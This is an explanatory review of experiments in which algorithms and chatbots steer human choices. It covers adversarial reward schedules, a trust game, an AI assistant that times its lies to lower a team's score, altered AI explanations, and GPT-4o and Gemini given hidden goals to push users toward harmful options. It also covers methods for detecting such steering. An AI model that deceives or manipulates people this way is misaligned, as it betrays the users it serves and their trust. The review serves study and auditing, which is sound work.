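Here aₜⁿ is the choice person *n* made on trial *t*, πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ) is the probability the network gave to that choice, and Θ is the network's adjustable weights. Training adds up a penalty for every choice in the records, and the penalty is large when the network gave the person's actual choice a low probability. A choice given a 90% probability adds 0.11 to the total, and one given a 10% probability adds 2.30. Dezfouli and colleagues used networks with only 3 to 10 units each.

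They then froze the learner model's weights and trained the adversary against it. In the first game, the adversary reads the learner model's internal state on each trial and decides which options will carry a reward. It scores a point whenever the learner model picks the target, the option the adversary has to promote. Training maximises the adversary's total score over the game, so it can give up a point now to gain several later.

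Finally, the adversary plays against new people. The learner model now tracks each person's choices instead of making its own. It updates its internal state after every choice, which gives the adversary a new prediction of what the person will do next.

### Rewards where nobody looks

The first game was a bandit task, a repeated choice between options with uncertain payoffs. Players chose 100 times between a left and a right square. After each choice they saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the adversary placed a reward behind one square, both or neither, and couldn't change this afterwards. It had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each square over the game, so someone who always chose the same square would earn 25 cents.

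Players learned only what was behind the square they chose, and the adversary's tactics depend on this. The simplified example below uses tactics from the simulations by Dezfouli and colleagues. The left square is the target.

| Trial | Reward behind left? | Reward behind right? | Player chooses | Player sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Left | Smile |
| 2 | Yes | No | Left | Smile |
| 3 | No | Yes | Left | Sad face |
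| 4 | Yes | No | Left | Smile |
| 5 | No | Yes | Left | Sad face |
| 6 | No | No | Right | Sad face |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Left | Smile |
| 8 | No | Yes | Left | Sad face |

Two early rewards get the player used to choosing left. By trial 3 she will probably choose left again, so the adversary uses up, or "burns", one of the rewards it must assign to the right square. An occasional reward is now enough to keep her on the left, so the adversary can save the other left-hand rewards for later. On trial 6 she tries the right square and finds nothing. Some players tend to switch back after a failure like this, so the adversary burns another right-hand reward on the next trial.

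After eight trials, each square has carried four rewards. The player has found all four on the left, in seven attempts, and none on the right, in one attempt. She is reasoning sensibly from accurate results, but the adversary controlled which ones she saw. This works better when the adversary forecasts choices more accurately. If players choose left 90% of the time when the adversary places a reward on the right, they will find only 2 or 3 of the 25 rewards there. Someone choosing at random would find 12 or 13.

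Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on the records of 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The 157 chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both squares gave equal rewards.

### Mistimed signals and misplaced trust

In the second game, a go/no-go task, players had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The rare shape appeared in 10% of 350 trials. The adversary could decide only when it appeared, and had no information about how the individual player was doing. People made an average of 9.5 errors when the rare shapes came at random and 11.7 when the adversary scheduled them, an increase of 23%. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes late in the game, when people are more likely to slip, but didn't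 bunch them all together, probably because players would then have stayed alert for them. The comparison excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, so it describes fairly attentive players.

The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, the human player received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary then chose whether to repay none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the tripled sum. To train the learner model, Dezfouli and colleagues had 232 people play against random repayments. People generally invested more after a generous repayment.

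One version of the adversary was trained to earn as much as possible, and 209 people played against it. It repaid generously at first, especially when a player had invested little, then cut its repayments sharply and paid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than it would have by repaying at random. Swindlers have long built trust this way, but the adversary learned the tactic from a score and a record of how people respond.

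The other version had to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible, and 155 people played against it. If a player invests 10 of her 20 units, the adversary receives 30, and repaying 10 leaves both with 20. If she invests only 4, she keeps 16 and the adversary receives 12, so she comes out ahead even if it repays nothing. The fair version therefore also had to build trust early, so that players would invest enough to make an equal split possible. It produced a smaller earnings gap than random repayments or the selfish version did. The same method can serve either purpose, depending on the goal its designer sets.

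### Choice engineers against choice architects

The bandit task came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein had announced the year before in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). They asked whether "choice engineers", who optimise rewards with a mathematical model of how people choose, could steer people better than choice architects, who rely on psychological principles. Contestants had to assign 25 rewards to each option over 100 trials so that players would choose one option as often as possible. In the static track, they fixed all the rewards in advance. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that could respond to each player's choices.

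A choice architect who wants someone to pick a target option might put all of that option's rewards at the start, because first impressions last, and all the other option's rewards at the end. Dan and Loewenstein tested this schedule on a simulated player that used Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm that estimates each option's value from its past rewards and mostly picks the better one. The player chose the target 55% of the time. A static schedule optimised for Q-learning raised this to 64%, and a dynamic one to 70%. But when they optimised the schedules for a different model of choice, called CATIE, the player chose the target only 53% of the time with the static schedule and 52% with the dynamic one, less often than when the target's rewards were simply put first.

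*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reported that choice engineering was the most successful approach with human players. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule used CATIE, a model designed by Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev that combines several tendencies, such as following recent trends, repeating earlier choices and exploring. This schedule beat those based on Q-learning and those based on intuition, even though CATIE was the wrong model for a simulated Q-learner.

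Another team's results complicate this conclusion. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the team's own entry, RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), which relied on the qualitative idea that people like patterns. In the team's analysis of competition data from 3,521 players, both versions of RaCaS did better than every other entry in either track. Players chose the target 70.4% of the time with one version and 69.2% with the other.

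The two accounts are compatible if they refer to different tracks. RaCaS was a dynamic entry, and the organisers' earlier 2023 paper on the results covered the static track. The CATIE schedule therefore almost certainly won the static track, while RaCaS won the dynamic track and had the highest score overall. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say their better version beat the top static entry by 3 to 8 percentage points, which implies that the static winner scored about 65%.

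| Method | Who made the choices | Share choosing the target |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards by rule of thumb | Simulated Q-learner | 55% |
| Static schedule, right model | Simulated Q-learner | 64% |
| Static schedule, wrong model | Simulated Q-learner | 53% |
| Dynamic schedule, right model | Simulated Q-learner | 70% |
| Dynamic schedule, wrong model | Simulated Q-learner | 52% |
| Best static entry | People | About 65% (inferred) |
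| RaCaS, two versions | People | 70.4% and 69.2% |
| Neural adversary | People | 70% |

The competition supports using quantitative models when the schedule has to be fixed in advance. It doesn't show that they work better than psychological insight in general, because the best entry overall was a short program based on a psychological hunch. Although the two faced different players, RaCaS also did about as well as the neural adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on hundreds of people, so steering choices in a game this simple wouldn't require deep learning.

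The static winner moved people about 15 points from an even split without using any information about the player. RaCaS, which responded to every choice, moved them only about 5 points further.

### How RaCaS used a pattern

RaCaS rewarded every second choice of the target in the first 11 trials, then every third, every fourth and every fifth, before making rewards more frequent again near the end. A player who kept choosing the target could work out the pattern and wait for the next reward. If she tried the other option, the pattern paused until she returned to the target. To use up the other option's 25 rewards, RaCaS placed them on trials where the target was also due to give a reward, or left them for the end of the game.

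The players tried to earn as much as they could, but they earned about 25 cents on average, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned more, 28 cents compared with 24.6 for the rest. Many rewards for the other option came in the last trials, so only players who were still exploring found them. The players lost very little money, which may also be why so few of them explored.

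Shani-Narkiss and colleagues take their result as evidence that people value regularity for its own sake, though they admit that they can't separate this from a liking for control or a dislike of risk. Much of the effect could have a simpler explanation. Because RaCaS hid the other option's rewards, players got more rewards from the target, and even a player with no interest in patterns would have come to prefer it. To isolate the effect of regularity, researchers would need to compare RaCaS with an algorithm that hid the other option's rewards equally well but rewarded the target at irregular intervals.

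### From rewards to advice

An AI adviser usually can't give rewards, but it can choose when to give wrong answers. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students each answered 25 trivia questions with help from an AI assistant. After discussing each question, the players divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted. The team then scored the points it had given to whoever was right. The assistant was right 75% of the time in the first ten rounds, then followed a plan to lower the team's score.

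Each lie cost the assistant some trust, so it had to ration them. One version of the planner used a psychological model in which trust depends on past successes and failures. If both count equally, the average level of trust in this model is:

trust = (1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures)

After eight right answers and two wrong ones, trust is 9/12, or 75%. One more wrong answer lowers it to 9/13, or 69%. The other version replaced this formula with a neural network that learned from the teams' earlier games. When the assistant lied, it backed the answer of the most accurate human player so far, if that player was wrong, so its false answer had the support of the person the team had most reason to believe.

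The neural version lowered scores significantly, and by more than the psychological version, whose effect could have been due to chance. Teams learned to distrust the assistant, but only after it had done substantial harm. Musaffar and colleagues didn't include an assistant that lied equally often at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from planning rather than from bad answers. But the difference between the two versions suggests that a better model of trust makes lies more harmful.

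An algorithm can also steer people by changing only the explanation that comes with its advice. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) asked people to make judgments such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. An AI system made a prediction and showed how much each fact, such as age or education, had contributed to it. Li and Yin trained a small neural network on the decisions of 272 people to predict how someone would respond to a case, prediction and explanation. They then searched for explanations that would push people towards a chosen answer while still appearing to support the AI's prediction.

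In one test, Li and Yin altered the AI's explanations to steer people toward predicting a high income for every man and a low income for every woman. The altered explanations made people's decisions significantly less fair, although the AI's predictions hadn't changed. People generally noticed nothing odd about the explanations. When Li and Yin aimed for accurate decisions instead, altered explanations improved people's performance in most tasks. Their model of human behavior predicted only 65% to 79% of decisions correctly, so an algorithm doesn't need very accurate forecasts to have some influence.

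This danger is more realistic than the one in the bandit task because many decision-support tools already give explanations. A hospital that audited only the accuracy of its software's predictions would miss it.

### Detecting a rigged schedule

In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way to detect adversarial rewards from users' behaviour. They fitted neural networks of only four units each to choices from the bandit and go/no-go tasks. Networks this small can show where a player's preference would settle if the same thing kept happening to her. Mathematicians call that preference a fixed point, or an attractor if nearby preferences move towards it.

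If a player kept choosing one square and never got a reward, her preference for it would settle at −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 under an adversary, on a scale where 0 means indifference. If these numbers are log-odds of choosing the same square again, as they appear to be, the probability rises from 44% to 75%. Players had apparently come to tolerate failure, which fits the tactic of rewarding the target heavily at first and only occasionally later. George and colleagues report that responses to rewards didn't change significantly.

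In the go/no-go task, the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues ran added only about two errors in 350 trials, even though the fitted network's fixed point for the rare shape changed sign, from −2.81 to +1.32. The fitted network can therefore shift a lot while people's behavior changes little.

To audit a platform, George and colleagues would fit such a network to its logs, find each user's fixed point after unrewarded choices and flag those outside the normal range. Establishing that range requires data from similar users whom nobody has steered. A range that included 95% of those users would also flag 5% of people on an honest platform, so an auditor would have to look for an excess of flags rather than treat each one as proof of steering. A preference can also shift because one option has become better.

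An auditor with access to the provider's records could run a more direct test by comparing the number of rewards the system placed behind each option with the number users found there. In the bandit task, the system would have placed equal numbers behind both options, but users would have found far more behind one. The auditor could then check whether the system tended to place rewards behind one option when it predicted that the user would choose the other.

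George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed point before any manipulation predicts how susceptible they will be (a correlation of −0.60), and that the 36% who resisted were close to indifferent at the start. This could help a platform protect vulnerable users or help an attacker choose them. The finding also needs a check for regression to the mean. If susceptibility is the change from a person's starting point, people who start low will tend to rise more even if the adversary affects everyone alike. The slope of susceptibility against starting point would be −1 if starting points did not affect where people ended up, and George and colleagues report −0.86.

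### Where the steering fails

An adversary can perform poorly against a type of learner it wasn't trained on. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested their adversary for humans on a Q-learner, it achieved a bias of only 55.2%, and their adversary for Q-learners achieved 58.1% against simulated humans. A Q-learner revises its estimate of an option only when it tries that option, so a few early rewards can keep it on the target for a long time. People need more frequent rewards and sometimes alternate between options for no obvious reason. These tests only show a failure to transfer between people and an algorithm, though, and the adversary for humans did work on 157 people it hadn't been trained on. People seem to be alike enough for one learner model to fit many of them, at least when they are choosing between two squares.

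Prediction errors are harder to avoid. The learner model was trained only on games in which nobody was steering the players. A successful adversary creates unusual sequences of rewards, for which the learner model's forecasts may be little better than guesses. Researchers call this extrapolation error. It is worse than random error because the adversary's training favours any tactic that appears to work, including those that appear to work only because the learner model is wrong. In the bandit task, the adversary achieved 76.4% against the learner model and 70% against people. Extrapolation error may explain part of that gap, though Dezfouli and colleagues also note that the training and test groups came from different pools of participants.

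Better data can reduce the problem. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used a similar method for a benign purpose, dividing a common fund among four players to encourage them to pay money back. They trained their simulated players on several hundred human games with many different sharing rules, and the simulated players then behaved almost exactly like new human players. Players earned more under the algorithm than under any of three simple rules, with less inequality than under the most profitable of those rules. An earlier project, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, describes a further remedy, which is to collect data from people who play under the trained algorithm, retrain the simulated players on it and repeat.

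The tasks are the most serious limitation. Players had no reason to prefer the left square to the right, could lose only a few cents and had no other source of information. A bias of 70% under these conditions is weak evidence that an algorithm could get someone to buy a product she doesn't want. Musaffar and colleagues say that their method suits tasks with immediate, clear feedback, and that real tasks rarely provide it.

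### What a shop or a feed would need

For this kind of steering to work outside the laboratory, people would have to make similar choices often, and the system would have to record both the choices and what followed. A social media feed meets these conditions, because every swipe is a choice and the next video is its outcome. A shop for phone plans would give an algorithm very little to learn from, because customers pick a plan only every year or two, and their needs would have changed by the time it had enough data.

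The system would also need to control most of what people learn from their choices. A feed can control which video comes next, but it can't make a dull one enjoyable. A shop controls its discounts, but customers also compare prices elsewhere, read reviews and find out whether the product works. In the bandit task, seeing what was behind the other square on each trial would have exposed the trick. Price comparison websites give shoppers similar information.

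Dezfouli and colleagues needed simulated people because training on real ones would have taken too long. A platform with millions of users can instead test its tactics directly on them and keep learning from their responses, much as chatbot developers can train on users' approval. It would then depend far less on a learner model and its extrapolation errors.

A company is also rarely bound by the rule that made the bandit task difficult. A shop doesn't have to reward customers equally often for buying a rival's product, so it can offer larger discounts on its own. Covert timing becomes useful when a regulator or a contract demands equal treatment. Suppose a delivery app has to give two restaurants the same number of surprise cashback rewards, which customers discover only after paying. It could assign one restaurant's rewards to evenings when a customer was likely to order there, and the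 other's to evenings when she was unlikely to order from it. The totals would match, but she would learn to expect cashback only from the first restaurant. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover the rewards customers receive, or require the app to show both offers before they order.

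## Whether psychological tactics make conversational AI more persuasive

The algorithms in the bandit and trust games steered people with rewards and repayments. A chatbot works mainly through what it writes, so a company that wanted to exploit people's biases would have to use verbal tactics, such as an appeal to fear, a false deadline or a remark about what everybody else has chosen. A chatbot can also change minds simply by arguing for one side, so to find out what the tactics add, researchers have to give two versions of a model the same goal and add tactics to only one. In the experiments that come closest to this, tactics made little difference to people's opinions, but their effect on what people do is less certain.

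### A hidden goal, with and without tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to play a user who wanted advice. Some scenarios were about purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and others were about emotional troubles, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that looked like an online scam, one that went over the user's budget, and one with a low initial price and an expensive subscription. For emotional troubles, the harmful options were avoiding the problem, venting, and blaming oneself. Participants rated the four options, talked with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

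All the chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had the participant's scores on a short personality test. The neutral version had instructions to help the user. The second version had the hidden goal of steering the user towards one particular harmful option, and its prompt offered 100 points for success, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same goal and points, plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, including guilt trips, charm and false urgency.

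| Share of decisions | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful purchases, 62.3% with the hidden goal and 35.8% with the neutral chatbot. The detailed results are more likely to be right, because their percentages for the four possible outcomes add up to 100% for each chatbot. Using the abstract's 35.8% would bring the neutral chatbot's total to 107.5%.

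The hidden goal raised harmful choices by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of scenario, and adding the list of tactics did not raise them further. But only 38 people discussed purchases with each manipulative version. Even treating each person's three decisions as independent, the purchase results are compatible with the list doing anything from lowering harmful choices by 14 points to raising them by 11.

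The version without the list could also have used tactics such as charm or urgency, because its prompt told it to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and the weak points her personality suggested, and then pick a strategy. So the experiment shows that a model like GPT-4o hardly needs a list of manipulative tactics, but it doesn't show that manipulation is useless. The version with the list rarely used the harsher tactics. When it discussed purchases, 30% of its replies appealed to pleasant feelings and 23% diverted the user's attention, while only 3% used urgency and 2% guilt.

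The list may even have made people more likely to suspect the chatbot. Among those who discussed purchases with the version with the list, 28.9% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in their comments afterwards, compared with 13.2% for the version with only a hidden goal and none for the neutral version. The difference between the two manipulative versions could be due to chance.

The high rates of harmful choices probably overstate what a chatbot could do to a real customer. The products had no brand names, so participants could not look them up, and they were not spending their own money.

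### Eight manipulative cues

Akbulut and colleagues tested two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave both versions a hidden goal and also instructed one to use eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an outside group, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, attempts to make users doubt their own perception, and attempts to make them doubt the people and institutions around them. False scarcity and pressure to conform correspond to two biases in choice, scarcity and social proof.

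Each participant worked on one of three subjects. In public policy, they said how far they supported a proposal and could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a real bonus on their strategy. In health, they chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial. After the experiment, everyone learned that the organisations and products were fictitious.

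A control group turned over cards instead of talking to the AI, and the cards also argued for one side. The comparison therefore measures how much more a conversation does than one-sided reading. Compared with balanced information, the AI's effect would probably have been larger. These percentages come from the counts in the paper:

| Outcome | One-sided cards | AI with hidden goal | AI with hidden goal plus cues |
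|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The rows on changing sides or preferences cover only people who at first disagreed with what the AI or the cards recommended. Akbulut and colleagues also measured whether people who already agreed came to agree much more strongly, and whether people would sign the petition or talk to an adviser. They compared the two AI versions on 12 outcomes in total. The instruction to use cues made a statistically significant difference to three, one in finance and two in health, and none of these involved spending money.

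The model did follow the instruction. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the version told to use cues contained at least one, compared with 8.8% from the version given only a goal. Replies with cues were more than three times as common, but the share of people who changed sides rose by only about 3 points, which could be due to chance. The cue rates are approximate because another language model counted the cues. It labeled about 95% of clear examples correctly, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult ones.

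Health looks like an exception, since the share who changed their preference rose from 41% to 55% with the cues. But the version without cues did unusually badly there. Among people who already preferred the recommended supplement, it strengthened that preference less often than the cards did. Participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 in health, compared with 4.3 in policy, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safeguards on health made it stiff and repetitive. The rating rose to 3.3 with the instruction to use cues, so perhaps the instruction mainly made the model better at conversation.

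In policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs if the model had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it had maligned an outside group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. This doesn't prove that fear and guilt backfire, because a model may use them when a user is already resisting, which would make them look ineffective even if they helped a little. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign which cue the model uses. No cue was significantly related to what participants did afterwards.

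Participants in India were more willing to commit money or sign a petition than those in Britain or the United States, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs in policy and health. These figures combine the AI and card groups, so the differences may reflect a general willingness to take part more than a particular susceptibility to AI.

### Facts against stories and moral appeals

The largest study of AI persuasion tested tactics that political campaigners use. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers gave the model one of eight prompts at random:

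- **Basic:** be as persuasive as possible.
- **Information:** present many facts and pieces of evidence.
- **Storytelling:** share personal experiences and build a narrative.
- **Norms:** show that other people agree, especially people like the user.
- **Moral reframing:** connect the position to the user's own moral values.
- **Deep canvassing:** draw out the user's views at length before arguing.
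- **Debate:** combine rhetorical devices from debates in the British Parliament.
- **Mega:** choose freely among all of these strategies.

The basic prompt, which let the model argue as it liked, moved opinions by 8.34 percentage points relative to a control group. The information prompt moved them 2.29 points more than the basic prompt, and the next best prompt 1.37 points more. The model was significantly less persuasive when it had to use moral reframing or deep canvassing than with the basic prompt.

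Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the techniques may be weak only when an AI uses them. Deep canvassing, for example, depends on the other person feeling heard, and people may find AI less empathic. The prompts also leave out most of the biases with strong evidence behind them. The norms prompt resembles social proof, which has little effect in messages, but no prompt told the model to anchor the user on a number or describe a choice as a loss. The study is therefore evidence against some well-known techniques of political persuasion, but it provides much less evidence about cognitive biases.

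Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about elections. They had chatbots argue for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland, and found that the models relied mostly on relevant facts and evidence. When the researchers stopped a model from using facts, it became far less persuasive. This is more direct evidence that factual claims matter than a comparison between prompts, because prompts differ in many other ways.

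### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the information prompt's success to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims an AI makes in a conversation, such as "Half of the patients waited more than four hours." A language model counted the claims, and its counts on a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87). Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.30 percentage points per additional claim. At that rate, a conversation with 25 claims would shift opinion 4.5 points more than one with 10.

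That increase is realistic, since a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. Newer models may make even more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per message from a more recent model, compared with 0.70 in the earlier study, though the older figure is an average across all the prompts and many small models.

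Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions in the study, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers. This leaves much of the variation unexplained, as the study's results with a reward model show. Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model trained on changes of opinion to pick the best of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation.

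They take these results as support for information density, since both numbers rose. But at 0.30 pp per claim, 1.15 claims would add only about 0.35 pp. If that rate applies here, about 2 pp of the gain from the reward model came from something other than the number of claims. The model may have picked replies with clearer arguments or more relevant facts, or replies that exploited biases. It gave scores without reasons, so we can't tell which from the total gain.

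Post-training that nobody in this study had directed at persuasion made a larger difference than the information prompt. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 percentage points more than the August 2024 version. The newer version's claims were also less accurate.

### Tailoring the message to the person

A chatbot might persuade people better by adapting its messages to their traits, views or circumstances, which is called personalised persuasion. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) tested this by having ChatGPT write advertisements, political appeals and health messages for people with particular personality traits or political leanings. They then compared the messages with participants' own psychological profiles, as *Tailored to you* (2026) describes. Messages that matched the reader were more persuasive, but this was judged largely by the readers themselves, and people can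 find a message persuasive without changing their minds.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured changes of opinion instead. They had people debate either another person or GPT-4, and sometimes gave that opponent facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) summarises the result as GPT-4 out-persuading humans in roughly two-thirds of trials when it had these facts. The exact figure was 64%, counting only debates in which one side did better. Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage over people was smaller and could have been due to chance. But a significant result with the facts and a non-significant one without them do not show that the facts made the difference. Showing that requires a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the facts, with enough participants.

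Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation in several ways. In one version they added the participant's initial opinion and reasons to the prompt. In others they trained the chatbot or the reward model on conversations that came with this information and nine other details about the participant, including age, party and trust in AI. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points to a baseline effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. The effect was real but about a fifth as large as that of the information prompt.

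The format may partly explain why this result differs from that of the study by Matz's team. An advertiser needs a profile to tailor a written advertisement to its reader. In a conversation, the user explains her objections and the model answers them, so even a chatbot that starts with no data about her soon begins to tailor its arguments, and a profile adds less.

Poorly matched tailoring can also make a message less persuasive than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals matched to the reader, generic appeals and appeals written for a different kind of person. The matched appeals raised more money than the generic ones in only one of its two studies, while the mismatched appeals did worst in both. A company with poor data might therefore do better to send everyone the same message. An experiment can also exaggerate the value of personalisation if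 it compares matched messages only with mismatched ones, rather than with a good generic message.

Other evidence is just as mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites large studies in which tailored messages did little better than strong generic ones. It also cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional tone or personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) still listed personalisation among the factors researchers needed to test systematically.

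To exploit a person's particular biases, a chatbot would need to know which ones she has, and questionnaires don't seem to help much. Sabour and colleagues tested whether 27 personal and situational factors, from age and education to obedience and self-esteem, predicted worse decisions. One factor was statistically significant for decisions about purchases and another for decisions about emotional troubles, but chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 27 tests. Similarly, in a replication of prospect theory in 19 countries, demographic details did not consistently predict who would show a bias.

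A record of behaviour could be more useful for personalisation than a questionnaire. A shop's records can show that a customer forgot to cancel three free trials, which her age and party would not reveal. Hackenburg and colleagues had no such data, so the 0.43 percentage point figure applies to political arguments tailored with survey answers and doesn't set a limit on personalisation in general.

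### Whether facts can work as a bias

Even when AI persuades people with facts, it may still be relying on a cognitive bias, because presenting a large number of facts may itself trigger one.

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1984) gave students either three or nine arguments for making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. Some students got strong arguments and others weak ones. The researchers told some that the exam might start soon enough to affect them, and others that it was years away. Students who expected to take the exam paid attention to the quality of the arguments. Nine strong arguments persuaded them more than three strong ones, and nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three weak ones. Students with nothing at stake agreed more when they saw nine arguments, strong or weak. They seem to have used a shortcut, assuming that a position with many arguments behind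 it is probably right.

In Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people evaluate arguments carefully when they have the motivation and ability to do so, and otherwise rely on cues such as the number of arguments or the speaker's expertise. Someone paid to discuss an unfamiliar policy with a chatbot for nine minutes may have little motivation or ability to evaluate its arguments. If 25 claims persuade her because there are so many of them, information density works through a heuristic.

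A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), suggests how this might work. It compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues and researched them beforehand. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

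Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people felt the persuader had made things up (r = 0.05).

This does not show that people were using a shortcut. A person who hears a plausible claim and can't check it may reasonably give it some weight. If the claim is false, she is deceived into a false belief, but that can happen without her judging the case by the number of arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues name three explanations that fit their data: each claim may add a little support, a longer list may be more likely to include the one claim that matters to a particular person, or people may take the length of the list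 as a sign that the case is strong.

Some of their other results are relevant to choosing between these explanations, but none is conclusive. The AI had a bigger advantage over humans among people who knew less about the issue, who would be more likely to rely on a shortcut but would also have more to learn. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 to 1.9 pp and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 pp. Opinions that people form without much thought usually fade faster, so if the AI had relied more on shortcuts than the humans did, its effect should have faded faster too. It did not, which is mild evidence against the shortcut explanation.

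The limits on the AI also changed several things at once. Long messages that arrive instantly contain more claims and give the reader less opportunity to think of objections to each one. People with limited time are more likely to accept a default or follow a wrong AI prediction, and they may also accept arguments more readily. A better test would copy Petty and Cacioppo's design by having a chatbot make few or many claims, strong or weak, to people with and without a stake in the issue. The shortcut explanation would be much more convincing if many weak claims persuaded only the people without a stake.

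Confidence is another possible cue. In *When large language models are more persuasive than incentivized humans, and why*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a persuader argued for a right or wrong answer. In the first version of the paper, people followed a language model about 68% of the time and human persuaders, who could win a bonus, about 60% of the time. A later version attributes part of the model's advantage to its more frequent use of emphatic words. But in the contest with debaters, the AI won despite using fewer emphatic words than the humans, so emphasis can't be essential.

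Counting claims also can't separate the effect of facts from that of biases, because a true statement can exploit a bias. The insurance assistant's claim that burglaries had doubled was accurate but misleading, and the information-density measure would count it as one more fact. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyses posts by covert AI agents in a discontinued field experiment, uses categories that could identify such claims. One is the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. The analysis applies this category when a post uses a vivid case as evidence that something is common, but not when emotional language merely accompanies a sound argument. Researchers could apply similar categories to the claims in persuasion experiments to check whether the most persuasive conversations contained more facts or more misleading ones.

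### From opinions to actions

Most of these experiments measured opinions, yet people's opinions and actions can respond to different things. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 pp. The researchers compared eight strategies:

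| Strategy | Effect on signing |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined | +23.7 pp |
| Planning when and how to act | +21.2 pp |
| Building up from small commitments | +20.6 pp |
| Facts about the issue | +16.2 pp |

The other four, which included appeals to emotion and to the regret people might feel later, fell between the last two rows. Facts about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. Psychological tactics therefore seem to matter more for action, although the differences are modest. The experiment also didn't test the model trying to persuade people without a strategy, so it can't show how much any tactic adds to a plain request.

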